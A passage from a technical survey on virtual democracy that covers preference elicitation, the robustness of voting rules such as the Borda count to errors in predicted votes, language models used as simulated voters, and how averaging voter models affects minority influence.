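where *V* is the VC dimension of the set, the largest number of issues on which the allowed policies can produce every combination of yes and no. If each policy is a weighted sum of *d* features, *V* is *d*. With this many pairs, every allowed policy's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population, so the chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the best available.

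The bound requires independent pairs drawn in proportion to how much each issue matters. A hundred answers from one person are not a hundred independent pairs, because they all reflect the same outlook. The measure of success counts agreements regardless of who agrees, so a policy can score well while the same minority loses on every issue. Qiu also proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for issues with three or more options, and these hold however large the sample is.

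Both frameworks produce one rule for everybody. A system that simulates a vote among separate voter models has to learn each model well, so it needs to ask each voter more questions.

### Choosing questions adaptively

So far the questions have been random. An adaptive method uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, which can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a volunteer will accept an extra half-hour of driving if the recipient has waited long enough, and the threshold is somewhere between 0 and 16 months. Asking about a wait of 8 months halves the range, and each further question about the midpoint halves it again, so after four answers the range is one month wide. If the waiting times were chosen at random, it would take about 30 questions on average.

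The same idea applies with many features. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) keeps a set of all the utility functions that fit what is known about a person and picks each comparison so that the answer splits the set. If the answers contain no noise, the number needed can grow roughly as d · log(1/ε) instead of d/ε.

Choosing the questions can also recover information that random ones miss. If every question uses two yes-or-no features, voters with weights (3, 1) and (2, 1) will always give the same answers, because both rank the four alternatives in the same order. They differ only on questions such as whether one unit of the first feature is better than two and a half units of the second. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove that random comparisons can be enough to predict further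 answers of the same kind while leaving the weights undetermined, even without noise. An algorithm that selects its own questions can learn the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

But the halving strategy is fragile. If the volunteer answers the 8-month question out of character, every later question will be about the wrong half. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) states its assumptions that the person has one true utility function and never makes a mistake in answering. Moral judgments often violate both.

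Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to compare random questions with two adaptive methods. One method asks about the pair that the current model scores closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps a probability distribution over possible preferences and asks the question whose answer should be most informative about them. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons involving 3 to 15 features, and the researchers tested the learned weights on 1,000 new comparisons.

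While preferences stayed fixed and answers were free of noise, both adaptive methods beat random questions. The results were mixed once the researchers broke the assumptions:

- **Changing preferences.** The simulated people switched to different weights partway through. With 5 features, the Bayesian method often overtook random questions again within 10 to 20 answers. With 10 features and a switch after 20 or 30 answers, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session. Their new questions still depended on answers that no longer applied.
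- **The wrong type of model.** When people decided by if–then rules, or used many features that the model lacked, the advantage mostly disappeared.
- **Noise.** When random noise affected only the final comparison, as in the random utility models of the car and food projects, the Bayesian method stayed ahead. When the weights themselves fluctuated from question to question, neither adaptive method helped much.

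Changing preferences are a realistic worry. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study in which many participants' fitted weights shifted from one day to the next over ten daily sessions. They suggest giving less weight to early answers, but an organiser would need to know in advance that those answers are the unreliable ones. All their results come from simulated people, and they call for experiments that give real participants adaptive and random questions.

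Some newer methods need fewer questions because they learn less. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) presents a method for finding only a person's best alternative. Comparing every pair of 15 alternatives takes 105 judgments, so the method updates the ranking after every answer and next asks about the highest-ranked pair it has not yet compared. This suits a fixed list, but virtual democracy also has to handle alternatives that do not exist yet. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) selects questions to estimate the preferences of the whole group. This is efficient if the organiser needs nothing else, but it does not produce a model of each voter.

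Answers to adaptively chosen questions are also harder to reuse. Zhang and Conitzer point out that the choice of questions depends on the type of model being fitted, so a researcher who later tries another type may need new answers, whereas random questions work for any model. Adaptive answers make a poor test set, because questions chosen where the model is unsure are unusually hard. The organiser therefore still needs a separate set of answers for testing.

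## Which voting rules tolerate errors in the predicted votes?

Every voter model gets some comparisons wrong, and the organiser cannot tell which. How much these errors matter depends partly on the voting rule. Kahng and colleagues ask whether a rule is likely to give the same result on the predicted votes as on the true ones. They prove that the Borda count is when the gaps between alternatives are large enough, and that pairwise-majority consistent rules can fail this test even when the majorities are clear.

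### A model of prediction errors

The proofs need an assumption about how errors arise, and Kahng and colleagues use the Mallows model. This model starts from a central ranking and makes every other ranking less likely the more pairs it orders differently. A ranking that differs on *d* pairs has a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is a number between 0 and 1. At φ close to 0 the central ranking almost always comes out, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. With φ = 0.5 and the central ranking a, b, c, the probabilities are:

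| Ranking | Pairs out of order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 38.1% |
| b, a, c and a, c, b | 1 | 19.0% each |
| b, c, a and c, a, b | 2 | 9.5% each |
| c, b, a | 3 | 4.8% |

Kahng and colleagues give each voter a separate Mallows distribution, centred on that voter's true ranking, and treat the predicted ranking as a random draw from it. Researchers usually use one central ranking for everybody and treat the votes as noisy estimates of a single true ranking. In Kahng and colleagues' model, voters can disagree without any of them being wrong, and the only errors are differences between a voter's true ranking and the predicted one.

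The more places separate two alternatives in the ranking, the more likely they are to keep their order. In the table, neighbours a and b come out in the wrong order 33% of the time, but a and c only 24% of the time. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) notes that this pattern holds in general.

### What a 90% test score means

An organiser cannot observe φ directly. What a test reveals is the share of comparisons that the model predicts correctly, which Kahng and colleagues call β (unrelated to the weights β in the voter models). To connect the two, they suppose that the test compares a voter's top alternative with the one in position κ. They then derive

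β = κ / (1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1) / (1 − φ^(κ−1))

For κ = 2 this simplifies to β = 1/(1 + φ), so an accuracy of 90% means that φ is about 0.11. For κ = 10 the same accuracy means that φ is about 0.71, because a model has to be much noisier to misplace alternatives that far apart one time in ten. The table shows what a score of 90% would imply for a ranking of 300 recipients:

| Position compared with the top (κ) | Noise (φ) | Neighbours in the right order | True favourite still first |
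|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 90% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 58% | 29% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 53% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 51% | 3% |

Kahng and colleagues use κ to represent the typical distance between the alternatives in a test, although real tests do not always compare the top alternative with one at a fixed position. Two recipients picked at random from 300 are about 100 places apart on average, so a model could score 90% on random pairs while ordering neighbours barely better than chance.

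### Why the Borda count is robust

The positive theorem concerns two alternatives whose average Borda scores in the true profile differ by 2*s*. The average is taken over the *n* voters, so a gap of 10 means voters place one alternative 10 positions higher on average. For any accuracy β above 1/2 and any ε above 0, there is a constant *T* such that if *s* is at least T·κ·log κ, the predicted profile puts the two alternatives in the right order with probability at least 1 − εⁿ. The required gap grows only slightly faster than κ, and the chance of getting the order wrong falls exponentially with the number of voters.

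The proof has four steps:

1. In one voter's predicted ranking, an alternative falls by *s* or more places with probability at most φ^s / (1 − φ). Each further place multiplies the bound by φ.
2. For the average score to fall by *s*, the falls in the individual rankings must add up to at least *ns*. Since the errors are independent, any particular way of dividing *ns* places among the voters has a probability of at most φ^(ns) / (1 − φ)ⁿ. Multiplying by the number of possible divisions gives a total of roughly (2e(s + 1)·φ^s / (1 − φ))ⁿ. Once *s* is large enough, the expression in brackets is below 1, and raising it to the power *n* makes it tiny.
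3. Two alternatives that start 2*s* apart can swap only if the higher one falls by at least *s* or the lower one rises by at least *s*. Step 2 bounds the probability of each.
4. The accuracy formula implies that φ is at most ((1 − β)/β)^(1/(2κ−1)). For a fixed β, this means that *s* has to grow in proportion to κ before φ^s becomes small. The extra factor of log κ makes up for the terms *s* + 1 and 1/(1 − φ).

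The condition does not depend on the number of alternatives, so adding recipients does not by itself increase the gap required. However, the guarantee is conservative. With φ = 0.71 and 50 voters, the bound in the proof is useful only when two recipients are about 36 places apart on average. It therefore does not help with closely ranked recipients at the top of the list, where the recipient is chosen.

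Kahng and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to other rules that give strictly fewer points for each lower position. They focus on the Borda count because it is practical and easy to explain.

### Why majority rules can fail

The negative theorem covers every pairwise-majority consistent rule. For any φ strictly between 0 and 1 and any set of three or more alternatives, Kahng and colleagues construct a profile with clear majorities and no cycle. With enough voters, the predicted profile will almost certainly also have no cycle but will give a different ranking.

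Three alternatives are enough to see how this happens. Suppose that 55% of voters rank x\*, x₁, x₂, the other 45% rank x₁, x₂, x\*, and φ = 0.5. In the first group, x\* and x₁ are neighbours, so the prediction keeps x\* ahead with probability 2/3. In the second group they are at opposite ends, so the prediction wrongly puts x\* ahead with probability 5/21, or about 24%. The expected predicted support for x\* over x₁ is therefore

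0.55 × 2/3 + 0.45 × 5/21 ≈ 47.4%

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Comparison | True support | Expected predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| x\* over x₁ | 55% | 47.4% |
| x\* over x₂ | 55% | 56.9% |
| x₁ over x₂ | 100% | 66.7% |

The true majority ranking is x\*, x₁, x₂, but the predicted one is x₁, x\*, x₂. Adding voters makes this error more likely, because the share of predicted votes that rank x\* above x₁ settles closer to 47.4%. x\* loses its majority over x₁ in about 68% of predicted profiles with 100 voters and about 96% with 1,000.

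The Borda count ranks x₁ first, x\* second and x₂ third before and after the errors. Their average scores are 1.45, 1.10 and 0.45 in the true profile, and about 1.19, 1.04 and 0.76 in the predicted one. With 100 voters, x₁ stays ahead of x\* in about 87% of predicted profiles, and with 1,000 voters it does so in practically all of them.

The rules differ because the first group puts x\* only one place above x₁, while the second group puts x\* two places below x₁. Prediction errors erase narrow preferences more often than wide ones, so the first group loses more of its influence on this comparison. A majority rule is sensitive to that loss because it counts a narrow preference in the true profile as a full vote, whereas the Borda count already gives narrow preferences less weight there.

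### Robust does not mean right

In this example the Borda count is stable, but it picks x₁ even though x\* is the first choice of 55% of the voters. An organiser who believes that a majority's favourite should win would reject that result even if every prediction were perfect. The robustness test compares a rule's output with the same rule's error-free output, so it doesn't show whether the error-free output is good. A rule that always sent the food to the nearest pantry would pass the test because it ignores the votes.

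Some newer work on noisy votes uses a different standard. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) compares the total benefit that voters get from the winner with the most they could have got from any alternative. The ratio of the best possible total to the actual one is the rule's distortion, so 1 is ideal. Votes follow the Plackett–Luce model, with a number *b* for how strongly differences in benefit drive them. In very large elections, the paper bounds the distortion of both the Borda count and Copeland's rule, a pairwise-majority consistent one, by

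b · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

The bound is about 2.6 for *b* = 2 and 5.1 for *b* = 5. It gets worse as votes become less random, because a firm vote for a slightly better alternative looks the same as a vote for a far better one. Since both rules have the same bound, this standard gives no reason to prefer Borda. However, the randomness here comes from the voters themselves rather than from a model's mistakes.

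Different definitions of "robust" can lead to different rules. *Robust voting under uncertainty* (2025) calls a rule robust if, under every probability distribution of preferences being considered, at least one person is more likely than not to get the outcome they prefer. If those distributions include ones in which everyone's preferences are certain, only weighted majority rules without ties qualify. This definition is meant to avoid ignoring everybody, whereas Kahng and colleagues want to keep prediction errors from changing the result.

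### How often results flip in simulations

The theorems don't show how often flips happen in elections of ordinary size. Kahng and colleagues simulated the Borda count with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They drew a true ranking for each voter, then repeatedly drew predicted rankings around those, and recorded how often each pair of alternatives changed order. In the simplest version, where all the true rankings varied around one shared order, they observed no flips when φ was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

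That result depends on two favourable conditions, low noise and agreement among voters. If the voter models score 90% in tests, φ stays below 0.3 only when the test compares the top alternative with the second or third, and at κ = 4 it is already 0.4. When φ is 0.3 and everyone's ranking varies around the same order, about 77% of voters agree on any two neighbours in that order, so there are hardly any close contests.

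The researchers also split the electorate so that some voters' rankings varied around the reverse order. At φ = 0.4, the highest average flip rate was below 1% in the united electorate, roughly 17% in a 70–30 split and roughly 40% in an even split. Flips occurred mostly between alternatives with nearly equal Borda scores and became rarer as the gap widened. Swapping two nearly tied recipients once may do little harm, but the charity makes this kind of choice many times a day.

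These simulations did not include any majority rules. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, estimated how often random errors change the winner under several rules. In his set-up, voters' true rankings are completely random, and each ballot has a fixed chance of being replaced by another random ranking:

| Rule | 3 candidates, 1% replaced | 3 candidates, 10% replaced | 4 candidates, 1% replaced | 4 candidates, 10% replaced |
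|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

Borda does only slightly better than Kemeny's rule, even though Kemeny's rule belongs to the family covered by the negative theorem. Copeland's rule does much worse when errors are rare, probably because it often produces ties. Plurality, which counts only first choices, is at least as stable as Borda, but that is a poor reason to adopt it. *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) constructs elections in which several nearly identical good candidates split the vote and a much worse one wins with just over an equal share of it.

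Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable rule among those that treat candidates evenly, give each voter little influence, and never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. He proves that this would follow from an older conjecture about plurality. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) proves that conjecture for three candidates when the corrupted votes are almost unrelated to the originals. In Heilman's setup, this means replacing more than 90% of the ballots, which is far more noise than any useful voter model would have.

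The rules rank differently in other electorates. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared five rules in simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters whose rankings varied around a shared order. Copeland and Borda were the most robust and plurality the least. The negative theorem shows that majority rules can fail on some profiles, but they may do well when voters largely agree. Borda is near the top in both studies, so it is a sensible default for an organiser who does not know what the electorate will look like.

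All these studies generate errors from a formula. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, instead compared language models' votes with real ones, including ballots from a participatory budgeting scheme in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents vote on which local projects to fund. They measured the share of project pairs that the simulated and human choices ranked in the same order. On the real Aarau ballots, the match for individual voters averaged only about 6%. The match between collective results was much higher. It averaged about 70% across the Aarau votes under two proportional rules, the method of equal shares and Phragmén's rule, and was clearly lower under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

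Equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can jointly afford them. It tends to fund many cheap projects, and having more winners makes two results look more alike, but equal shares kept a clear advantage when the researchers equalised the number of winners. The collective results matched closely even though the individual votes matched poorly, which also suggests that some of the agreement comes from the projects' costs or general appeal rather than from correct predictions of each voter. The study did not test the Borda count, so it doesn't show how Borda compares with the proportional rules.

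### When errors are shared or uneven

The Borda theorem assumes that the errors in different voters' predictions are independent, which is why the chance of a flip falls so quickly as the number of voters grows. If the errors of any two voter models instead have correlation ρ, averaging over *n* voters reduces the noise only as much as averaging over *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent voters. With ρ = 0.1, 100 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of voters is equivalent to more than ten.

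Voter models can share errors even when they are fitted separately. If the features omit whether a pantry has a refrigerator, every model will make similar errors about donations of milk. The problem may be greater when one language model simulates every voter. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which the order of the alternatives on the ballot affected language models' votes. This effect can bias all the simulated votes towards the same alternative.

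Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how far language models share errors. They asked sixteen models to estimate how a population had answered 961 survey questions, then calculated how many randomly chosen people a poll would need to match each model's accuracy. The best model was as accurate as a poll of 23 people. Combining all sixteen would have matched a poll of 207 people if their errors had been unrelated, but it matched a poll of only 25. The models estimated the answers of a whole population rather than individual votes, so these figures do not apply directly to voter models, but they show that averaging many predictions can leave most of the error in place.

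Comparing models with one another will not reliably expose such errors, because an error that all the models share produces no disagreement. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether disagreement among six language models could identify unreliable estimates of survey answers. Disagreement worked better for estimates of the difference between two groups than for estimates of one group's answers. A shared error that affects both groups equally cancels when one group's estimate is subtracted from the other's. Similarly, an error affects a ranking if it favours a particular kind of recipient, but not if it raises every recipient's score equally.

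The Mallows model also assumes that errors depend on an alternative's position in the ranking and not on what the alternative is. Evidence from language models contradicts this. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) had three models predict the answers of 340 Americans from six facts about each person, such as age and party. On a five-point question about whether vaccines are safe, GPT-5.4-mini's average prediction was 0.67 points too favourable, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.56 points too sceptical. No voting rule can be relied on to correct errors that all go in the same direction, and more information about each person may not remove them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulated people built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and still found stereotyping and ideological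 bias.

Kahng and colleagues also use the same φ for every voter. Their proof still works if accuracy varies, provided that φ is the value for the least accurate model, but the required gap may then be much larger. Unequal accuracy also gives people unequal influence. In a choice between two alternatives, a voter whose model is right with probability *q* adds an expected 2*q* − 1 votes to the margin of the side they support, which is 0.9 votes at 95% accuracy and 0.4 at 70%. In Huang and Lee's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error on the vaccine question was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. A vote based on such predictions would reduce Republicans' influence even though each person formally had one vote.

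### Voting with probabilities

So far each voter model has produced a single predicted ranking. It could instead give the voting rule a probability for each preference. Suppose the models give two volunteers a 51% chance of preferring recipient a to recipient b, and give a third volunteer a 95% chance of preferring b. If the system counts only each volunteer's more likely preference, a wins by two votes to one. If it divides each volunteer's vote according to the probabilities, b wins by 1.93 to 1.07. If the probabilities are accurate and the votes are independent, b would have about a 71% chance of winning a real vote.

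*Making Group Decisions from Natural Language-Based Preferences* (Mohsin, Luo and colleagues, 2021) works out this method for random utility models. Listing the probability of every possible ranking is impractical, since 10 alternatives can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. The Borda count and Copeland's rule need only the probability that each voter prefers *x* to *y*, which a Thurstone–Mosteller model gives directly. An alternative's Borda score is then the sum, over all voters, of its probabilities of beating each other alternative.

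Mohsin and colleagues also ask whether the winner from divided votes would win if the computer drew one complete ranking per voter from the same models. Let *d* be the margin of victory, roughly the number of votes that would have to change to produce another winner. With *m* alternatives and *n* voters, the two winners agree with probability at least

1 − 2 · m! · e^(−d²/(d + 2n))

For 1,000 voters, four alternatives and a margin of 150 votes, the bound on the probability is 99.9%. The factorial in the bound makes it useless for a few dozen voters and hundreds of recipients, although the true probability may still be high. In a test with models of 1,000 Moral Machine respondents and four alternatives at a time, the two winners were nearly always the same, even when the margin was small. Both winners came from the same voter models, so the test could not show whether real people would have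 chosen them.

The researchers compared predictions with human-labelled preferences in online discussions about choosing a college. They trained their models on discussions of two colleges and predicted the group's choice in 13 discussions of three colleges. With the Borda count, divided votes and single predictions each gave the right winner in 7 cases. With Copeland's rule, divided votes gave the right winner in 8 cases and single predictions in 7. Thirteen cases are too few to show whether dividing votes helps.

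Whether dividing votes improves the result depends on what the probabilities represent. In the example with the three volunteers, they described the organiser's uncertainty about each person's vote, whereas in the example with x\* and x₁, they described random errors around each model's central ranking. Dividing votes according to those error probabilities would give x\* exactly 47.4% support against x₁, so a majority rule would always get the order wrong. Using each voter's most probable ranking instead would recover the true profile.

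Another safeguard is to limit the damage when predictions are wrong. Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025), in *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, study voting rules that are given everyone's true ranking and unreliable predictions of how strongly people feel. They identify the best trade-offs between benefiting from good predictions and limiting the worst-case harm from bad ones. *Shortlisting* (2026) warns that following predictions blindly can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, and notes that surprisingly few papers apply this approach to social choice. Virtual democracy cannot use the rules of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues as they stand, because its rankings are themselves predictions. An organiser who wanted a comparable guarantee would have to collect at least some real votes on the decision.

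## What is lost when the voter models are averaged into one?

Noothigattu and colleagues average 1.3 million voter models into one summary model so that a car can decide in a split second. The summary usually picks the same winner as a full vote of the models, but it changes how much influence each person has.

### How the summary model is built

The summary model has the same form as a voter model, and its weights β̄ are the average of the individual weights, (β₁ + … + β_N) / N. For the car, 1.3 million lists of 23 weights become a single list of 23.

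Ideally the summary would reproduce the mix of rankings that all the voter models generate together. That mix has no convenient formula in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, so Noothigattu and colleagues match the values of the alternatives instead:

1. For an alternative *x*, draw one value from each voter's model and average the *N* draws. The result is normal with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N).
2. A summary model with weights β gives *x* a normal value with mean β·x and variance 1/2.
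3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another. Between these two it equals (β̄·x − β·x)² plus a term that does not depend on β, so β = β̄ is the best choice for every *x*.

The first step already averages the voter models into one. If half of the voters value an alternative at 2 and the other half at −2, the average is 0, the same as if nobody cared either way.

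### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The summary model assigns a probability to each ranking of the available alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues treat each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking, and ask which voting rule to apply. They prove that the choice of rule hardly matters, because the alternative with the highest β̄·x is a winner under nearly every standard rule.

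The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. With three alternatives, the ranking abc must be at least as common as bac, acb as bca, and cab as cba.

The rule must have two properties. It must be neutral, so that exchanging two alternatives in every ranking exchanges their results. It must also be monotonic, which means that moving a winner up in some rankings never makes it lose and never turns a loser into a winner. The argument then runs as follows:

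1. Suppose a has a typical value μ_a at least as high as b's, μ_b. For any two numbers *u* > *v*, the model is more likely to draw *u* for a and *v* for b than the reverse, by a factor of e^(2(u − v)(μ_a − μ_b)), which is never below 1. Adding up all the draws that lead to a given ranking shows that a swap-dominates b.
2. Now suppose that some rule elects b but not a. Wherever a ranking with a above b is more common than its swapped twin, exchange a and b in the surplus. These changes only move b up and a down, so by monotonicity a still loses.
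3. The new profile is the original one with a and b exchanged. Since b won originally, neutrality requires a to win now, which is a contradiction. The rule must therefore elect a whenever it elects b.

The alternative with the highest typical value swap-dominates all the others, so it wins or ties for first under plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other rules. The car only has to compute β̄·x for each possible outcome and choose the highest. Since β̄·x is the average of the voters' typical values, the chosen outcome has the highest average utility.

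This procedure is also stable under the Borda count and Copeland's rule, meaning that removing losing alternatives never changes the winner. Ordinary votes lack this guarantee. Suppose half the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count elects x, but it elects y if u and v are removed.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend these results using two weaker relations. Under pairwise-majority dominance, a dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. Under position dominance, for every *k*, at least as many voters place a among their top *k* as place b there. The two can conflict in an ordinary profile, as in this example with 11 voters:

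| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |

Six of the 11 voters prefer a to b, so majority-based rules elect a. But b has more first places than a, five to four, and more places in the top two, nine to eight, so the Borda count elects b. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears when all the rankings come from one random utility model whose values follow any of several common distributions, including the normal, so that rules as different as Borda's and Kemeny's choose the same alternative. They think this helps designers who have to justify a system's decisions, because they can cite the merits of every rule that would have made the same choice.

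That justification is weaker than it sounds because the theorems describe the summary model, in which every "voter" is a noisy copy of the same average person. The separate voter models can produce majority cycles, or profiles like the one above where the rules give different results. Averaging removes the voters' real disagreement before any rule is applied. An organiser who averages has therefore already chosen between competing views, and the rules give the same result only because they are applied to the averaged model.

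### How often averaging changes the decision

To measure the effect of averaging alone, Noothigattu and colleagues again used simulated voters. For each decision, they compared the summary model's winner with the winner of a Borda count over the rankings from all the separate models. With five alternatives and 10 features, the share of decisions in which the two winners matched rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew. They repeated the comparison with the voter models from the Moral Machine data, using 3,000 test cases. A full count over 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they estimated it by repeatedly drawing a random voter and a random ranking from that voter's model.

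| Test | Same winner |
|---|---|
| Simulated voters, 5 alternatives, 10 features | 93.9% |
| Simulated voters, 3 alternatives, 10 features | 96.2% |
| Simulated voters, 5 alternatives, 20 features | 94.7% |
| Moral Machine, 2 alternatives | 98.2% |
| Moral Machine, 10 alternatives | 95.1% |

The simulated voters formed a single cluster around one average. Any two of them would disagree on roughly four in ten random comparisons, but their deviations from the average pointed in all directions and mostly cancelled out. Averaging works best under these conditions, and an electorate with two opposed camps would have been a harder test.

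The Moral Machine result comes from models of real people but does not show whether the system treats minorities fairly. With two alternatives, the Borda count is a majority vote, so a score of 98.2% means the summary nearly always picks the alternative the predicted majority prefers. The score would be just as high if a group lost every vote under the full count and nearly every one under the summary.

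### Consistent voters count for more

An average can also let a minority overrule a majority. Suppose a charity averages the models of three volunteers who care only about the size of the recipient organisation. Two prefer larger organisations, and the weight on size in their models is 1. The third prefers smaller ones, and the weight is −3. The average is (1 + 1 − 3) / 3 = −1/3, so the smaller organisation always gets the food.

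A vote among the same three models gives the opposite result. If each model casts one vote for its more likely choice, the larger organisation wins by two to one. It also wins if each model splits its vote according to the probability of each choice. For organisations one unit apart in size, the first two volunteers each choose the larger with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the third chooses the smaller with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%, so the larger organisation gets 1.68 votes and the smaller one 1.32.

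The length of β reflects how predictable a person's choices are, so the third volunteer outweighs the other two by answering more consistently. *Intuitions of Compromise* describes a related problem with adding up utilities, called fanaticism, in which the sum favours the strong opinions of minority subgroups.

The sum that *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) discusses at least reflects how strongly people feel. The third volunteer may have no strong feelings and just apply one simple rule every time.

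Short questionnaires make this worse because some set of weights is more likely to fit all of a person's answers, as was probably true of many Moral Machine voters. The fitted length of β then depends on where the algorithm stops or how heavily it penalises large weights, so these choices partly determine the voter's influence on the average.

A simple fix is to rescale every voter's weights to length 1 before averaging. The three volunteers then have weights of 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1/3, and the larger organisation wins. Rescaling gives each person equal influence on the average, but it does not give each group a proportional share of the decisions.

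### How much a minority loses

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, work out that share for a population of two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weights, scaled to length 1, and the minority makes up a share α of the population. The differences between alternatives are equally likely to point in any direction. Real groups are less uniform, but the simplification makes it possible to calculate exactly who wins each dispute:

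1. A voter's choice between *x* and *z* depends only on which side of a dividing line the difference *x* − *z* falls, and the line is perpendicular to the voter's weights. If the two groups' weights are ω degrees apart, the groups disagree on a fraction ω/180 of all pairs.
2. The average lies between the two groups' weights. Its angle φ from the majority's weights satisfies tan φ = α sin ω / (1 − α + α cos ω).
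3. The average sides with the minority against the majority on a fraction φ/180 of all pairs, so the minority wins φ/ω of the disputes.

For a 30% minority at 90 degrees to the majority, tan φ = 0.3/0.7 and φ is about 23.2 degrees. The minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26% of the disputes. At 150 degrees φ falls to 18.8 degrees, and the minority wins only about 12.5%. The same formula gives the other rows of the table:

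| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the 30% minority wins | All pairs decided as the minority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 88% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% | 76% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the groups nearly agree, averaging lets the minority get its way in a close to proportional share of disputes. That share shrinks as the groups move apart, because opposite weights cancel and the remaining weights favor the majority.

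Feffer and colleagues show that averaging gives the 30% minority less than a proportional share, but a majority vote on each pair would give it even less. If the two groups' models voted separately, the majority would win every dispute at any angle, so the minority would get nothing.

### Strategic answers

The table covers the case where everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues also analyse a game in which each group may report false weights, still of length 1, to bring the average closer to its true weights. They look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither group can gain by changing only its own.

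Whatever the minority reports in this game, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true weights. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium.

In the earlier example of a 30% minority at 90 degrees, the average lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's true weights when both groups are honest. If the majority instead reports weights 25.4 degrees away from its true ones, on the side facing away from the minority, the average lands on the majority's true weights, and the share of disputes the minority wins drops from 26% to zero. The minority can do no better than to keep answering honestly, so this is an equilibrium.

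An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true weights is below 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority and 125 degrees for a 45% minority. Beyond it, at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

People answer comparisons rather than report weights, so real manipulation would be cruder, but a voter could still answer as a more extreme person would. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members would not need to coordinate if they knew the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Because the original system does not rescale the weights, a voter could also gain influence by answering more consistently than they would if they were sincere. Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to do any of this, since the website was built to study people's judgments, but voters who knew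 that their answers would steer real cars might have a reason.

Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways of combining the weights. Taking the median of each weight separately gives no individual a reason to lie, but if the majority all have the same weights, the result is exactly those weights, and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship follows the model of one randomly chosen voter. It rewards honesty and lets a 30% minority win 30% of disputes on average, but economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance. The objection is weaker if the charity draws a new voter for each of thousands of donations than if one draw sets the policy for every car.

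### Averaging directions instead of weights

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, keep a single summary model but replace the ordinary average, which minimises the sum of squared distances to the voters' weights, with an "angular mean", which minimises the sum of squared angles to them.

With two groups, the angular mean lies a fraction α of the way from the majority's weights to the minority's, where α is the minority's share of voters. If a 30% minority has weights 150 degrees from the majority's, the angular mean is 45 degrees from the majority's weights, so the minority wins 45/150, or 30%, of the disputes, instead of the 12.5% it wins under the arithmetic mean.

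Baharav and colleagues prove a guarantee for any number of groups, which they call long-run individual proportionality. Over many decisions, a group that makes up a share α of the voters agrees with the collective ranking on at least a share α of all pairs. The proof requires the same symmetry between directions that Feffer and colleagues assume. The ordinary average has no such guarantee, because when two groups are exactly opposed, the smaller one agrees with the collective ranking on no pairs.

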